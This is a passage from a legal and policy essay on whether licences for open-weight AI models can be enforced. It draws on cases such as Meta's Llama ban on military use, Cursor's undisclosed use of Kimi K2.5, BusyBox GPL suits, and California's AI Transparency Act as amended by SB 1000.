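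A Meta executive told Reuters that any use of its models by the People's Liberation Army was unauthorised and contrary to its acceptable use policy, which bans military use. Meta also played down the importance of a single outdated model, given how much China was investing in AI. It did not announce any legal action, and it is hard to see what action would have worked. The researchers may have got the weights from a mirror without accepting Meta's terms, and a Chinese court would be unlikely to order China's military to stop using the model.

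The researchers named the model and described the purpose in a published paper, so this was one of the rare cases in which a licensor could learn of a secretive organisation's banned use by reading about it. Meta had about the best evidence a licensor could hope for, but no practical way to act on it.

Days after the report, Meta announced that it would let US government agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril, use Llama for defence and national security work. The ban on military use remained in the policy for everyone else, while Meta decided case by case which armed forces it would help. A copyright owner is entitled to do that, but it makes the ban look less like a fixed safety rule and more like a restriction that Meta can waive for those who pay or those it favours.

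Eight months earlier, Meta had answered a US government agency's question about how openly released models might affect people's rights and safety. In the reply, which Henderson and Lemley quote, Meta said the risk of such effects was why its Llama 2 use policy "prohibits specific high risk use cases".

### Stable Diffusion as an unused test case

Henderson and Lemley give an example where the lack of lawsuits cannot be explained by the violators being foreign soldiers or anonymous criminals. The licence on Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator, contains the same ban on harassing others as BLOOM's and also prohibits several related harms. People have nevertheless modified open image generators to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent, and some have built businesses on it.

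Websites that sell such pictures have to advertise, and the harm to the people in them is plain. Henderson and Lemley call these cases "perfect test cases" for the licence terms, yet the model's developers had sued nobody over them. Henderson and Lemley do not think cost explains the lack of lawsuits, because many developers are large companies and some lawyers would probably take such a case for free.

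In August 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney sued a group of website operators under California's law against unfair business practices. The city therefore did not have to prove that anyone owned a copyright in the model or that the operators had accepted a licence. The suit shows that at least some people who misuse open image models can be found and taken to court.

### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

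The best-known dispute of 2026 was about giving credit. In March Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool and was valued at $29.3 billion, launched its Composer 2 model and presented it as evidence of its own research. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* describes how a developer known as Fynn routed the tool's traffic through a program on their own computer and read the name of the model the tool was calling. The name included "kimi-k2p5". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

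Fynn's post about it drew 2.6 million views. Within hours, Cursor confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi. Lee Robinson, a Cursor executive, said that about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, said it had been a mistake not to mention Kimi in the announcement.

Kimi K2.5 was released under the MIT licence with one added paragraph, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces in *13 posts tagged “kimi”*. If a commercial product has more than 100 million monthly users or brings in more than $20 million a month, its maker must "prominently display" the name Kimi K2.5 on the user interface. Given its size, Cursor very probably passed the revenue threshold, and VentureBeat thought the company might not have met the display requirement.

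Moonshot congratulated Cursor rather than complaining. It said it was proud that Kimi had provided the foundation, and added that Cursor was using the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". It is therefore uncertain whether anyone broke a licence. Fireworks may have had its own agreement with Moonshot that did not require the name to appear. Moonshot has not published the terms. Whatever they were, a court would be very unlikely to hear a complaint from Moonshot about a use the company had publicly called authorised.

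Unlike the BusyBox plaintiffs, Moonshot made no public demands. It had some reason to be pleased, since people had just learned that Cursor, a leading American product, depended on its model. That publicity probably helped Moonshot more than a credit in Cursor's interface would have.

Moonshot's next major licence, released with the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, was stricter. A company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially if its group revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months. Moonshot may have planned this before the Cursor affair. The new term is easier to police than the old one because hosting companies advertise which models they offer, so Moonshot can check their price lists against its list of signed agreements.

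### Rakuten AI 3.0 and DeepSeek V3

On 17 March 2026, the Japanese e-commerce company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0, which it called Japan's largest high-performance AI model. Rakuten had developed it as part of a government programme to support domestic AI. The announcement gave the model's size as about 700 billion parameters. Rakuten's model card (2026) gives the exact figure as 671 billion, with 37 billion active at a time, the same figures as for DeepSeek V3.

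Users quickly noticed that the settings in Rakuten's configuration file matched those of DeepSeek V3, according to KOCPC, a small Taiwanese technology site. The site also reports that Rakuten left out DeepSeek's MIT licence file, published the model under an Apache 2.0 licence, and added a file crediting DeepSeek only after people objected.

The MIT licence requires only that its text and the copyright notice stay with every copy. If KOCPC's account is right, Rakuten's only violation was the missing licence file. DeepSeek is not known to have complained.

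Rakuten's reputation still suffered. In *日本と ASEAN・グローバルサウスが構築すべき 非覇権型 AI協力の枠組み* (2026), a policy brief on international AI cooperation, Ikumo Isono and Satoru Kumagai of a Japanese government-backed research institute wrote that loose use of the phrase "domestic AI" had damaged trust in the whole industry. Their criticism was about transparency, and they did not discuss the licence.

In May, Rakuten's chief executive, Hiroshi Mikitani, publicly defended building on foreign models in *AI の導入・活用の徹底的な強化に向けた意見* (2026), a submission to a government panel on digital policy. He argued that Japan would fall behind if it insisted on making everything itself, and that the state should keep supporting domestic AI built on the best open models from abroad, as long as they raised no security problems. In July, Rakuten's model card still did not name DeepSeek and credited only "the open-source community".

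### Which breaches could be put right

The duties that Cursor and Rakuten were accused of neglecting resemble the GPL's. A company that has left out a copyright notice can add it in an afternoon and keep selling the same product, as the router makers could. Public criticism was enough to get an admission from one company and, it seems, a new file from the other. Both did less than Monsoon agreed to do. Neither is known to have appointed anyone to prevent a repeat, and Cursor's promise to name its base model next time falls short of displaying the name in the product.

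A military research institute would have to abandon its project to comply with a ban on military use; it could not comply just by adding a file. A website that sells sexual images of people without their consent would also have to abandon its project. The developer obtained no change in either case. To that extent, the outcomes varied with the kind of term that was broken.

The LLaMA leak fits less well. The breach was about sharing, as in the BusyBox cases, but nobody could undo it once strangers had copied the files. The outcome seems to depend on whether a known company can fix the problem cheaply and wants to keep offering the same product. Those conditions hold for most breaches of attribution duties but for hardly any breaches of use restrictions.

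Five episodes are too few to prove a pattern, and all of them are known because somebody published the evidence. Developers may have settled other disputes through private letters, as the Software Freedom Law Center usually did.

The developers also contributed little to the two corrections. An outsider with a debugging tool exposed Cursor, and other users examined Rakuten's files. Both companies then made corrections out of embarrassment, because they had presented the models as their own achievement. That pressure works only on people who have claimed credit they did not deserve. The ChatBIT paper openly credited Llama, so the same pressure would not have worked there.

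### Do the licences work without suits?

Supporters of use-restriction licences can reply that lawsuits are a poor measure of success. If a company's lawyers read the licence and cancel a forbidden project, there is no breach to sue over. McDuff and colleagues took this view in 2024, writing that the restrictions deter misuse "even without aggressive enforcement".

They offered no evidence for that sentence. They counted 41,700 repositories on Hugging Face under RAIL licences in January 2024, which shows that the people releasing models liked the licences. They also interviewed four researchers and developers who had chosen such terms for their own releases. Asking company lawyers how often they had stopped a project because of a model's licence would be a better test, but nobody is known to have done this on any scale.

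Some indirect evidence suggests that corporate lawyers take the terms seriously. In August 2026 Cooley advised companies that the licence is "the threshold issue" in choosing an open-weight model, ahead of copyright and regulation. Its checklist includes confirming that the licence permits the planned use and tracing the licensing history of any model that came through an intermediary or that somebody else has fine-tuned. A law firm would have less reason to publish such advice if its clients routinely ignored licences, though firms also publish advice to attract work.

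Meta's exception for defence contractors is stronger evidence that the ban influenced some companies. Lockheed Martin could have downloaded Llama and used it on a classified network, where Meta would never have found out. If such contractors had been willing to ignore the ban, Meta would have had little need to announce that they were exempt. The ban had no visible effect on the Chinese army, but it apparently mattered to American arms companies with large legal departments.

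Kimi K3 may be another example. On the day Moonshot released the weights, Willison found seven providers offering the model, most at Moonshot's price. Hosting companies usually undercut each other on open models, so the matching prices would make sense if these providers had signed the agreement the licence requires. Willison does not say whether they had.

Cursor and Rakuten both have lawyers, yet both appear to have overlooked licence duties that would have been very easy to meet. The audits by Jewitt and colleagues found that very few applications carry forward the special terms of the models they use. Perhaps the lawyers at these companies never saw the licence, because an engineer can download a model and build on it long before anyone asks the legal department.

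Deterrence also depends on what lawyers expect to happen if their client is caught. In 2011, a lawyer advising a router maker could cite the $90,000 in damages awarded against Westinghouse, and an injunction. There is no such award for a lawyer advising a company about BLOOM today, who may also have read Henderson and Lemley's warning that many of these terms are probably unenforceable. Cautious lawyers will often recommend compliance anyway, because following a licence usually costs less than litigating whether it is binding. That calculation changes when the licence forbids the product's main purpose, as it would for a company selling crime predictions.

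## Who would sue, and what could a court order?

Erik Andersen kept a "hall of shame" of companies that had broken BusyBox's licence. His father sent out warning letters, but for years Andersen did not follow up when companies ignored them. Landley (2012), in *Two different "risks" here*, recalls inheriting this backlog when he took over the project and deciding to file suits as an experiment.

The developers wanted compliance more than money, and the Software Freedom Law Center represented them for free. Corbet (2012), in *A tempest in a toybox*, reports that the Software Freedom Conservancy received just over $200,000 from legal settlements in its 2010 financial year. In a comment on that article, Landley explained that he had wanted somebody else to enforce the licences because developers who did it themselves tended to burn out and stop programming. Kühn and Sandler (2016), in *The Importance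 of Following Community-Oriented Principles in GPL Enforcement Work*, write that settlements usually failed to cover even the Conservancy's staff costs. It had received no enforcement income since its 2012 financial year, so a company looking for a return on its legal spending would probably have stopped.

### What a model developer would gain or lose

Meta would have some advantages over Andersen as a plaintiff. It can afford lawyers, and whatever rights exist in Llama probably belong to it alone. But companies that own code have rarely enforced the GPL. Corbet points out that by 2012 most Linux kernel developers worked for companies, which therefore owned much of the code but had "remarkably little taste for GPL enforcement in any form".

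A developer would also gain little from most suits over misuse. If Meta sued someone for using Llama to harass a former partner, Meta would pay for the lawsuit, but the victim would get most of the benefit. The suit might protect Meta's reputation, but it would also draw attention to Llama's role in the harassment.

A developer that sues over model weights could lose because the court rules that copyright does not cover them. The BusyBox plaintiffs ran little risk of such a ruling about software. Every other user of the model would then learn that the licence was weaker than it looked. The ruling could also undermine the commercial terms, such as Meta's requirement that very large companies get a separate licence. Until a court decides the issue, a cautious company has to allow for the possibility that the licence is enforceable, so a developer may reasonably prefer to leave the question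 unsettled.

Henderson and Lemley add that if developers win a precedent that makes online terms easier to enforce, it could be used against them, because many of them train models on text collected from websites whose terms forbid it. They suggest this may be why Google has not sued the companies that reportedly collect YouTube videos for training. Meta has interests on both sides, because it trains models and also tries to stop others from collecting posts from its platforms.

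Henderson and Lemley expect developers to enforce terms against competitors long before they enforce them against harmful uses. Developers have a business reason to stop rivals, but usually no comparable reason to stop someone who uses a model to stalk people. Henderson and Lemley say AI companies have already threatened researchers who published unwelcome results, accusing them of breaking the terms by distilling a model.

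A non-profit could take on some of this work, as the Conservancy did for BusyBox. It would own no rights in the model, so it would still need the developer's cooperation to bring a copyright claim. No organisation is known to be doing this for model licences.

### Which users resemble device makers

A plaintiff does not need a very strong case to get the attention of a company that sells routers or televisions, because the company has stock in warehouses, contracts with retailers and a brand to protect. Tim Bird, an engineer at Sony, worried that a supplier's mistake, such as providing the wrong version of the BusyBox source, could lead to a recall of millions of unrelated products. Corbet quotes Bird calling this a "nuclear outcome".

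Some users of model weights are in a similar position:

- **Manufacturers** that put a model inside a phone, car or laptop distribute a copy with every sale. As with BusyBox, the mistake may come from a supplier that the manufacturer knows little about.
- **Hosting companies** advertise the models they offer and have customers who depend on them.
- **Software companies** that build a product on a model have customers, investors and often a legal department.

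Such companies would often rather comply than litigate, so a licensor could expect some success against one that left out a required notice or failed to get a commercial licence. The licensor might also persuade a carmaker to remove a minor feature that broke a use restriction.

However, most of these companies don't want to make malware or harass anyone. A hosting company's customer might, but the licensor would have to show that the hosting company was responsible for the customer's conduct. The people who do want to misuse a model may be anonymous, live abroad or have no money, and criminals don't have retailers who might cancel their orders. A company that sells crime predictions falls between these groups, because it has an address and customers but would find it expensive to comply.

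### Injunctions and the destruction of copies

Publishing the source code, even late, largely repairs a GPL violation. But if someone uses a model to write malware that shuts down a hospital's computers, deleting the model afterwards does not undo the damage.

In one respect, an injunction suits a use restriction better than it suited the GPL. The BusyBox plaintiffs wanted source code, and stopping distribution was their fallback when they could not get it. A developer that bans weapons work wants the defendant to stop that work, which is what an injunction would require.

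Getting an injunction could be difficult. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case that courts have also followed in copyright disputes, the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must show it has suffered irreparable injury that money cannot adequately compensate. The judge also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest. Enforcing a ban on designing warheads would serve the public interest, but Meta would have to show injury to itself, and a warhead would mainly endanger other people. Meta could point to the damage to its reputation, which is real but harder to prove.

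A plaintiff who wins an injunction also has to check that the defendant obeys it. If Westinghouse had ignored the order against it, the plaintiffs could have bought another television and examined the software. An AI developer usually cannot see whether a company has restarted a banned project on the company's own servers. The developer would need the judge to order regular reports or inspections, and a judge might hesitate to supervise a company's computing for years.

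The Copyright Act also lets a court order the destruction of infringing copies. A company that hands over televisions loses goods it has paid for and cannot easily replace, but one that deletes a model may lose only the time needed to download the files again. The loss would be greater if the order covered a version the company had spent months fine-tuning, but an engineer could keep a copy on a small drive.

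Neither remedy would recall weights that people have already copied around the world. A court can order the person who uploaded a model to take it down, but the thousands of people who downloaded it are not parties to the case. The BusyBox plaintiffs did not have this problem because they wanted more people to have the code, and the GPL lets everyone keep and share copies.

A judge might not be able to undo the results of misuse either. Suppose a website has used an image model to make sexual pictures of real people. If the model's developer sued for copyright infringement, the judge could order the site to delete its unlicensed copies of the weights. But the pictures are not copies of the weights, and the developer probably owns no copyright in them. The people shown would need their own legal claims to get the pictures removed.

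### Compliance officers and settlements

The BusyBox compliance officers were appointed under settlements, not court orders. Kühn (2012) explains in *Some Thoughts on Conservancy's GPL Enforcement* that the purpose was to give others one person at the company to contact about future violations. The officer could check the source code before each product release, but an officer responsible for a use restriction would have to monitor what employees did with the model every day. That might work in a hospital group that already supervises its software, but it would make little sense for a criminal working alone.

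A settlement could do more than a judgment if the defendant wanted to stay in business. A firm that had sold crime predictions could agree to delete them, tell its police customers not to rely on them, and notify the people it had labelled as likely criminals. Monsoon's duty to tell customers about their rights is a rough precedent. These steps would not compensate anyone already arrested because of a prediction, but they could prevent further harm. However, the threat of damages may not be enough to make the firm agree.

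### How much money a court could award

Statutory damages for wilful infringement are capped at $150,000 per work, and a model's weights would probably count as one work. A commenter on Corbet's article thought the cap applied to each copy, which would make infringement ruinously expensive for almost any product. The table gives this per-work maximum, assuming that copyright covers the weights and that the developer registered them in time.

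| Situation | Calculation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| One company makes one unlicensed copy | 1 work × $150,000 | $150,000 |
| The same company makes 10,000 copies | 1 work × $150,000 | $150,000, or $15 a copy |
| One company copies three separate models | 3 works × $150,000 | $450,000 |
| Twenty unconnected companies each copy the same model | 20 infringers × $150,000 | $3 million, but only $150,000 from each |

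Releasing a model in several versions would not necessarily raise the limit, because the Act counts all parts of a compilation or derivative work as one work. A defendant would argue that the fine-tuned and compressed versions were all derived from the same original. Suing more people at once may not raise it either. In *Desire v. Manna Textiles* (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed only one award against a fabric supplier and the companies that had sold clothes made from its fabric, because the supplier shared liability with all of them. Someone who uploaded a model might argue that they likewise share liability with everyone who downloaded it.

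Daniel Ravicher charged $550 an hour in the Westinghouse case. At that rate, $150,000 would pay for about 270 hours of one lawyer's time. A dispute over whether copyright covers model weights at all would take far more than that. A court can also make the loser pay legal fees, but a developer could not count on this.

The developer could instead claim its actual losses and the defendant's profits. The losses would be as hard to prove as they were for BusyBox. The claim for profits is the larger threat to a company with high revenue, but the defendant could argue that most of its profit came from its own work. Someone who misuses a model for harassment or propaganda may not have made a profit.

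A contract claim would have the same problem with losses. A licence could set a sum in advance for each breach, but American courts generally refuse to enforce such a sum if it is a penalty rather than a reasonable estimate of the loss. A developer would find it hard to estimate what it loses when someone else is harassed. Any money awarded would also go to the developer rather than the victim.

### Toybox and the 2012 dispute

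Companies that wanted to avoid the risk of a BusyBox suit could comply with the licence or stop using BusyBox. In early 2012, Bird promoted a project to replace it with Toybox, a permissively licensed program that Landley had started in 2006 and later put aside.

The project complained on its website that plaintiffs had demanded control over products and software unrelated to BusyBox. But Matthew Garrett, a Linux kernel developer, thought that enforcers were using BusyBox to get the source code of more interesting programs, above all the kernel, and that companies wanted a replacement so that they could break the kernel's licence more safely.

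Bird denied this and said Sony already had a compliance policy. In LWN's *Comments on "Garrett: The ongoing fight against GPL enforcement"* (2012), a collection of readers' posts, Bird estimated that ten companies could write a usable replacement for BusyBox for $10,000 each. Bird also estimated that a large company would expect a lawsuit of this kind to cost roughly a million dollars, including delays to its products. On those figures, replacing BusyBox would be worthwhile even for a company that thought it had only a one-in-ten chance of being sued, and sharing the work made it cheaper still.

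By then Landley regretted the suits. In *Garrett: The ongoing fight against GPL enforcement*, Landley (2012) said the suits had never added a line of code to BusyBox, had driven more than one company away from Linux, and were a big part of why Google kept GPL programs other than the kernel out of Android. He had stopped taking part in 2008, according to *Clarification on a few points* (2012). Another LWN reader said a company had hired Landley to work on Linux, including licence compliance, and had then been sued in his name while he worked there.

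Kühn replied for the Conservancy that the aim had been to get source code to the people who had bought the devices. He credited BusyBox enforcement with source releases that led to OpenWrt, a replacement operating system for routers, and SamyGo, a similar project for Samsung televisions. Landley answered that the code behind OpenWrt came from negotiations with Cisco in 2003, before anyone had filed a BusyBox suit. Kühn and Landley were partly judging the suits by different goals. A company that had not changed BusyBox had no improvements to give back, but its customers could still benefit from the source code for the rest of the device.

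Kuhn also defended the Conservancy's demands. It asked companies to comply with every open source licence in a product to spare them repeated complaints, and because the same scripts often built all the software. It asked them to pay its costs so that donors who obeyed the GPL did not pay for those who broke it. *Kuhn: Busybox GPL enforcement concerns resolved* (Webster, 2012) relates that Kuhn met Bird that February and reported afterwards that many of the engineer's worries came from inaccurate rumours, and that Sony itself had not backed Toybox. Bird's concern about control over future products had some basis, though. Xterasys had agreed to stop shipping BusyBox until the plaintiffs' lawyers had checked its source code, and Best Buy claimed that the plaintiffs had wanted to approve its future releases.

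Landley's claim that the suits shaped Android's policy is harder to assess, since he offered no statement from Google to support it. According to Toybox's own FAQ, the project exists because of a dispute over version 3 of the GPL. The FAQ also describes how Apple avoided that version by staying on older versions of its programming tools for more than five years while it paid for replacements. Companies can be willing to spend a lot to escape a licence even when nobody is suing them.

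The Conservancy soon needed BusyBox less. In May 2012 it announced that several kernel developers, including Garrett, and developers of the file-sharing program Samba had asked it to enforce their copyrights too. Edge (2012), in *SFC expands license compliance efforts*, pointed out that the Conservancy could now pursue kernel violations directly. Toybox also succeeded, and Google now includes it in Android.

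### Moving to another model

A company can often replace a model more easily than a device maker could replace BusyBox. Several strong models are available under MIT or Apache 2.0 licenses, and many hosting companies offer them through similar interfaces. An engineer may only need to change a few settings and test the product again, although a company that fine-tuned the old model would have to fine-tune the new one too.

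There is little direct evidence that strict licences drive users away. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found in 2025 that models with acceptable use policies were gaining download share, which suggests that most users will accept restrictions on things they never planned to do. A company planning a forbidden use has much more reason to switch models. If Meta started suing weapons makers over Llama, those companies could move to a permissively licensed model and continue their work. The suits would protect Meta's reputation without necessarily preventing any weapons work.

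A company that switched from BusyBox to Toybox no longer had to publish that program's source code, but using different software to list files harmed no one, whereas a harmful use of AI is just as harmful with another model. Use restrictions would have more effect if no permissively licensed model could do the job, so they matter most when the restricted model is clearly the best available.

In that case, a user might train a substitute on the better model's answers. Henderson and Lemley describe this as a common way to make smaller models that perform nearly as well. It costs more than switching to an existing model, and collecting the answers may break the licence. But people also publish large collections of model outputs, and someone who trains on one may never have agreed to the original developer's terms. Henderson and Lemley think a court reluctant to allow outright copying of a model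 might still be sympathetic to training a new one on its outputs, because developers defend their own training on other people's work in much the same way.

### Patrick McHardy's claims over Linux

Private enforcement can also attract people who care more about payment than compliance. Patrick McHardy had been a leading developer of netfilter, the firewall software in the Linux kernel. For several years he sent warning letters to electronics companies in Germany, usually over real GPL violations. v. Welser, in *Opposing the Monetization of Linux*, describes how such claims typically developed:

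1. The company received a letter about a clear and often accidental violation. It fixed the problem and signed a promise not to repeat it, with a penalty payable to McHardy if it did.
2. McHardy found another violation and asked for a second promise, this time with a minimum penalty.
3. He then alleged many more violations, some based on unusual readings of the GPL, and demanded penalties that often exceeded €10,000 each.

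German procedure helped McHardy. Courts there often grant preliminary injunctions without hearing the other side, and a company usually has to sign a promise backed by a penalty to show that it will not infringe again. A company that breaks the promise pays the person who obtained it, whereas the fine for breaking an injunction goes to the state. McHardy could also withdraw a request for an injunction at any time, which let him avoid an unfavourable ruling.

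In 2017 McHardy bought a satellite television receiver from Geniatech, found no source code or offer to supply it, and obtained an injunction in Cologne. Geniatech fixed the violation but refused to sign the promise, and it appealed. At the hearing in March 2018, the judges doubted that McHardy was a joint author of the kernel, which more than 15,000 people had edited. They thought he could at most enforce rights in his own contributions, and he had not clearly shown what those were. He withdrew his request and had to pay the legal costs, according to Welte (2018), in *Report from the Geniatech vs. McHardy GPL violation court hearing*.

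Geniatech claimed that McHardy had pursued at least 38 cases, demanded €1.8 million in one and collected more than €2 million in total. The court did not check these figures. Welte supported enforcement by individual developers and had won the first German GPL case, but he objected to enforcement for personal profit.

The signed promises are the most worrying part of this for users of AI models. As v. Welser points out, once a company had signed one, McHardy's ownership of the code no longer mattered in a later dispute. A developer that doubted its copyright in model weights could likewise threaten a company that did not want a lawsuit, settle cheaply in return for a signed promise, and then have a contract that did not depend on copyright. If the developer went bankrupt, someone else might buy its rights and do this on a larger scale. Such a buyer would find plenty of violations of broad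 terms such as BLOOM's ban on disparaging others.

### The enforcement principles

The Software Freedom Conservancy and the Free Software Foundation published *The Principles of Community-Oriented GPL Enforcement* in October 2015, partly because they had learned of enforcement that did not follow the community's customs. The principles make compliance the main goal and lawsuits a last resort. Enforcers may ask for money to cover their costs and deter violations, but they should not put financial gain first or accept payment to ignore a violation. They should check each violation carefully and let companies that made honest mistakes regain their rights by fixing them.

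These principles do not bind anyone who rejects them. McHardy never endorsed them, and Kühn and Sandler criticised him publicly in 2016 after trying for two years to discuss the matter with him. In 2017 kernel developers made a commitment that companies could rely on. Under the *Linux Kernel Enforcement Statement* in the kernel documentation, a company that fixes a first violation within 30 days of notice permanently regains its licence from a developer who signed. More than a hundred developers have signed, including Linus Torvalds and Bird, but not McHardy.

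McHardy's former colleagues took him to court in Germany. Under the settlement in the District Court of Mannheim's *Court Order* (2022), McHardy and the three plaintiffs may not enforce their rights in the kernel or netfilter without the consent of a majority of netfilter's core team. They also need that consent to enforce penalties under promises that companies had already signed. If one of them pursues a company without it, the company can use the settlement as a defence.

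Model developers could adopt similar rules, with some changes. Thirty days is a reasonable time to add a missing notice, but a website selling sexual images of real people should not get thirty days to stop. The rule against taking money to ignore a violation would be awkward for a developer that sells exceptions to its own safety terms. Developers could also promise in the licence not to sue people who test a model's safety in good faith, which would protect researchers even if someone else later bought the rights.

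## What changes when a statute stands behind the licence?

A developer that objects to how someone uses its model may have a doubtful legal claim and little to gain from suing. A legislature can address both problems by imposing duties on users who never accepted a licence and having public lawyers enforce them. In 2024 California acted less directly, passing a law that required AI developers to include certain terms in their licences.

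### California's AI Transparency Act

The Act, also called SB 942, requires developers to make their systems put a hidden mark, or "latent disclosure", in the images, video and audio they generate. The mark gives details such as the developer's name, the system and the time. The marking rule does not cover text, so among open-weight models it matters most for image generators such as Stable Diffusion. It does not ban any use of a model.

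Someone who downloads an image generator can alter it so that it stops adding the mark. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) originally dealt with this through the licence. A developer with more than a million monthly users had to "require by contract" that licensees keep the marking function. If the developer learned that a licensee had disabled it, the developer had 96 hours to revoke the licence, and the licensee then had to stop using the system.

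That last duty came from the statute. The state could have asked a court to enforce it without proving that copyright covers the weights or that the licensee had clicked "accept". But the duty applied only to licensees, and someone who had downloaded the files from a mirror could have argued that they were not a licensee.

These rules were in force for less than two months. The legislature had postponed their start from January to 2 August 2026. That month, Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explained the 96-hour deadline to companies and warned that a pending bill, SB 1000, could greatly expand the law. SB 1000 became law on 30 September and took effect immediately, replacing revocation with what Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) calls a notice, remediation and reporting process. The table compares the two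 versions of the law, using the text of SB 1000 published by CalMatters (2026).

| | From 2 August 2026 | Since 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those with over 1,000,000 monthly users | Any whose system the public can use in California |
| When granting a licence | Require the licensee by contract to keep the mark | Notify the licensee of its duties under the Act |
| On learning of a licensee's breach | Revoke the licence within 96 hours | Terminate the licence or send a notice within 72 hours |
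| Licensee's duty | Stop using the system after revocation | Fix the system or stop using and sharing it within 96 hours of a notice, and report back |
| If the licensee does not comply | Public lawyers may seek an injunction | The developer must report it to the Attorney General |
| Penalty | $5,000 per violation | $5,000 per violation |

The Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsel can sue for the penalties, and each day a developer is in breach counts as a separate violation. A developer that sent a notice 30 days late could owe $150,000, which equals the maximum statutory damages for wilfully infringing one copyrighted work. The rule about counting days does not mention licensees, so it is less clear what a licensee who ignored a notice would owe.

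Henderson and Lemley's 2025 article uses California's old revocation rule, which required anyone whose licence had ended to stop using the system, to show that lawmakers trust licence terms. The Act no longer contains that rule. A licensee must now fix the system or stop using it only after receiving a notice. The state can enforce that duty, but a developer that terminates a licence without giving notice must rely on copyright or contract law.

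The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis of the June draft, says the changes were meant to fit common licensing practices. Apache 2.0 grants an irrevocable copyright licence, so a developer that used it had no obvious way to obey a law requiring revocation. The June draft still required certain licence terms, but the final version requires only a notice. TechNet, a technology trade group, had also complained that the bill made developers police their customers' compliance, and asked that it impose duties directly on licensees.

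Developers must still act, but only if they know that an "identifiable" licensee has altered the system, and the Act does not require them to monitor anyone. A developer that lets people download weights without giving their names will seldom know this. Unmarked pictures are also weak evidence of alteration, because common screenshot and compression tools can strip the watermark from a picture made by an unaltered model.

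SB 1000 also removed the provision that let public lawyers seek an injunction against a licensee. They might still get one under California's unfair competition law, which the San Francisco City Attorney used against websites selling sexual images.

Another part of the Act may affect open-weight models more than its licensing rules do. From 1 January 2027, a website that offers model weights for download must not knowingly offer a system that fails to add the required marks. The California Legislature added this rule in 2025, and SB 1000 left it in place. California will be able to enforce it against a host without claiming any rights in the model, whereas Meta had to claim copyright in LLaMA when it asked GitHub to remove it.

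### Revoking a licence after the download

After a licence is revoked, the weights stay on the former licensee's computer and work as well as before. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recognised this in the *Background* chapter of its 2024 report on open models, which notes that developers who publish weights "cannot rescind access to the weights" and can no longer see what users do with them. Even if a website removes the files, people who already have them can pass them on. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

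Organisations that answered NTIA's request for comments made similar points. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies and civil society groups, called the release of weights irreversible. Hugging Face noted that people can share weights privately or through peer-to-peer networks.

GitHub put more weight on websites. It argued that most material posted online remains obscure, so a model's wide availability depends on the platforms that help people find it. If that is right, removing an altered model from popular sites would reduce its use even if some copies survived. NTIA also noted that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. This helps with takedown requests, because a data centre's owner is easier to find than someone with a copy at home.

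The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes schoolboys using "nudification" apps to make nude pictures of their classmates. If such an app ran on an open image model, the model's developer could revoke the operator's licence, and a hosting company might then refuse to serve the app. A boy running the same model on his own computer would still be able to use it after his licence ended.

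### The NTIA report and US policy since

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) considered whether the government should restrict the release of powerful models, monitor them, or promote openness. Under one possible restriction, an agency would "require review and approval of model licenses" before developers released the weights.

Such an agency could have rejected vague terms or insisted on a ban on weapons work. But official approval alone would not have made anyone enforce the licence, and the developer would have had the same weak reasons to sue. NTIA itself wrote in its background chapter that use restrictions "can be hard to enforce".

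Meta was more confident, and cited Llama 2's use policy in its reply to NTIA. Databricks, a data and AI company, argued that developers should be free to publish even the most advanced models, because the benefits substantially outweighed the added risks.

NTIA recommended that the government not restrict open weights at that time, but collect evidence and keep the option of restricting some models later. It warned that restrictions could hinder safety research and push investment abroad, while other countries kept releasing models. Restrictions could also miss existing harms, because people were making sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent, with models far smaller than NTIA's 10-billion-parameter threshold for powerful models. Some commenters added that the First Amendment might protect the publication of weights as speech.

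Since then, federal policy has moved further from restricting open models. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the report in January 2025, and his AI Action Plan that July encouraged developers to release open models. In August 2026 Cooley cited reports that the White House's voluntary guidelines for reviewing advanced models do not apply to open-weight ones. In September, leading AI executives met Trump and endorsed a plan that favours self-regulation over government oversight, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The federal government is thus leaving use restrictions largely to developers, while several of the best-known developers have started releasing models without such restrictions.

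### The EU exemption for open-source models

The European Union's AI Act gives developers a reason to avoid licence restrictions that would stop a model from counting as open source. The Act requires companies that supply general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation and give certain information to businesses that build on them, but it exempts open-source models from these duties. Cooley points out that developers of open-source models must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, are not exempt under any licence.

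To qualify, a model must have a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines give examples of terms that disqualify a licence, including research-only use and restrictions based on how many users a company has. Llama's user threshold appears to be such a term.

BLOOM's list of forbidden uses is harder to classify. The licence is free and excludes no company because of its size, so BigScience could argue that it leaves the model open to everyone for ordinary purposes. But a licence that bars hospitals from using the model for medical advice limits how people may use it. A developer that wants to be sure of the exemption can choose Apache 2.0 instead.

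The incentive to do so is probably modest. A well-run company will have much of the documentation anyway, and developers of the most capable models have nothing to gain. Still, a developer that adds restrictions may end up with more paperwork than one that adds none, which is an odd result for anyone hoping that licences will prevent misuse.

The AI Act also bans some uses directly. One is using only a person's profile or personality traits to predict whether they will commit a crime. The ban is narrower than BLOOM's, because it allows systems that help people assess facts already linked to a crime. But it would apply to a firm selling such predictions in Europe whether the firm used BLOOM, a model under an MIT licence or one it had trained itself. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

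### Should legislatures or licensors decide?

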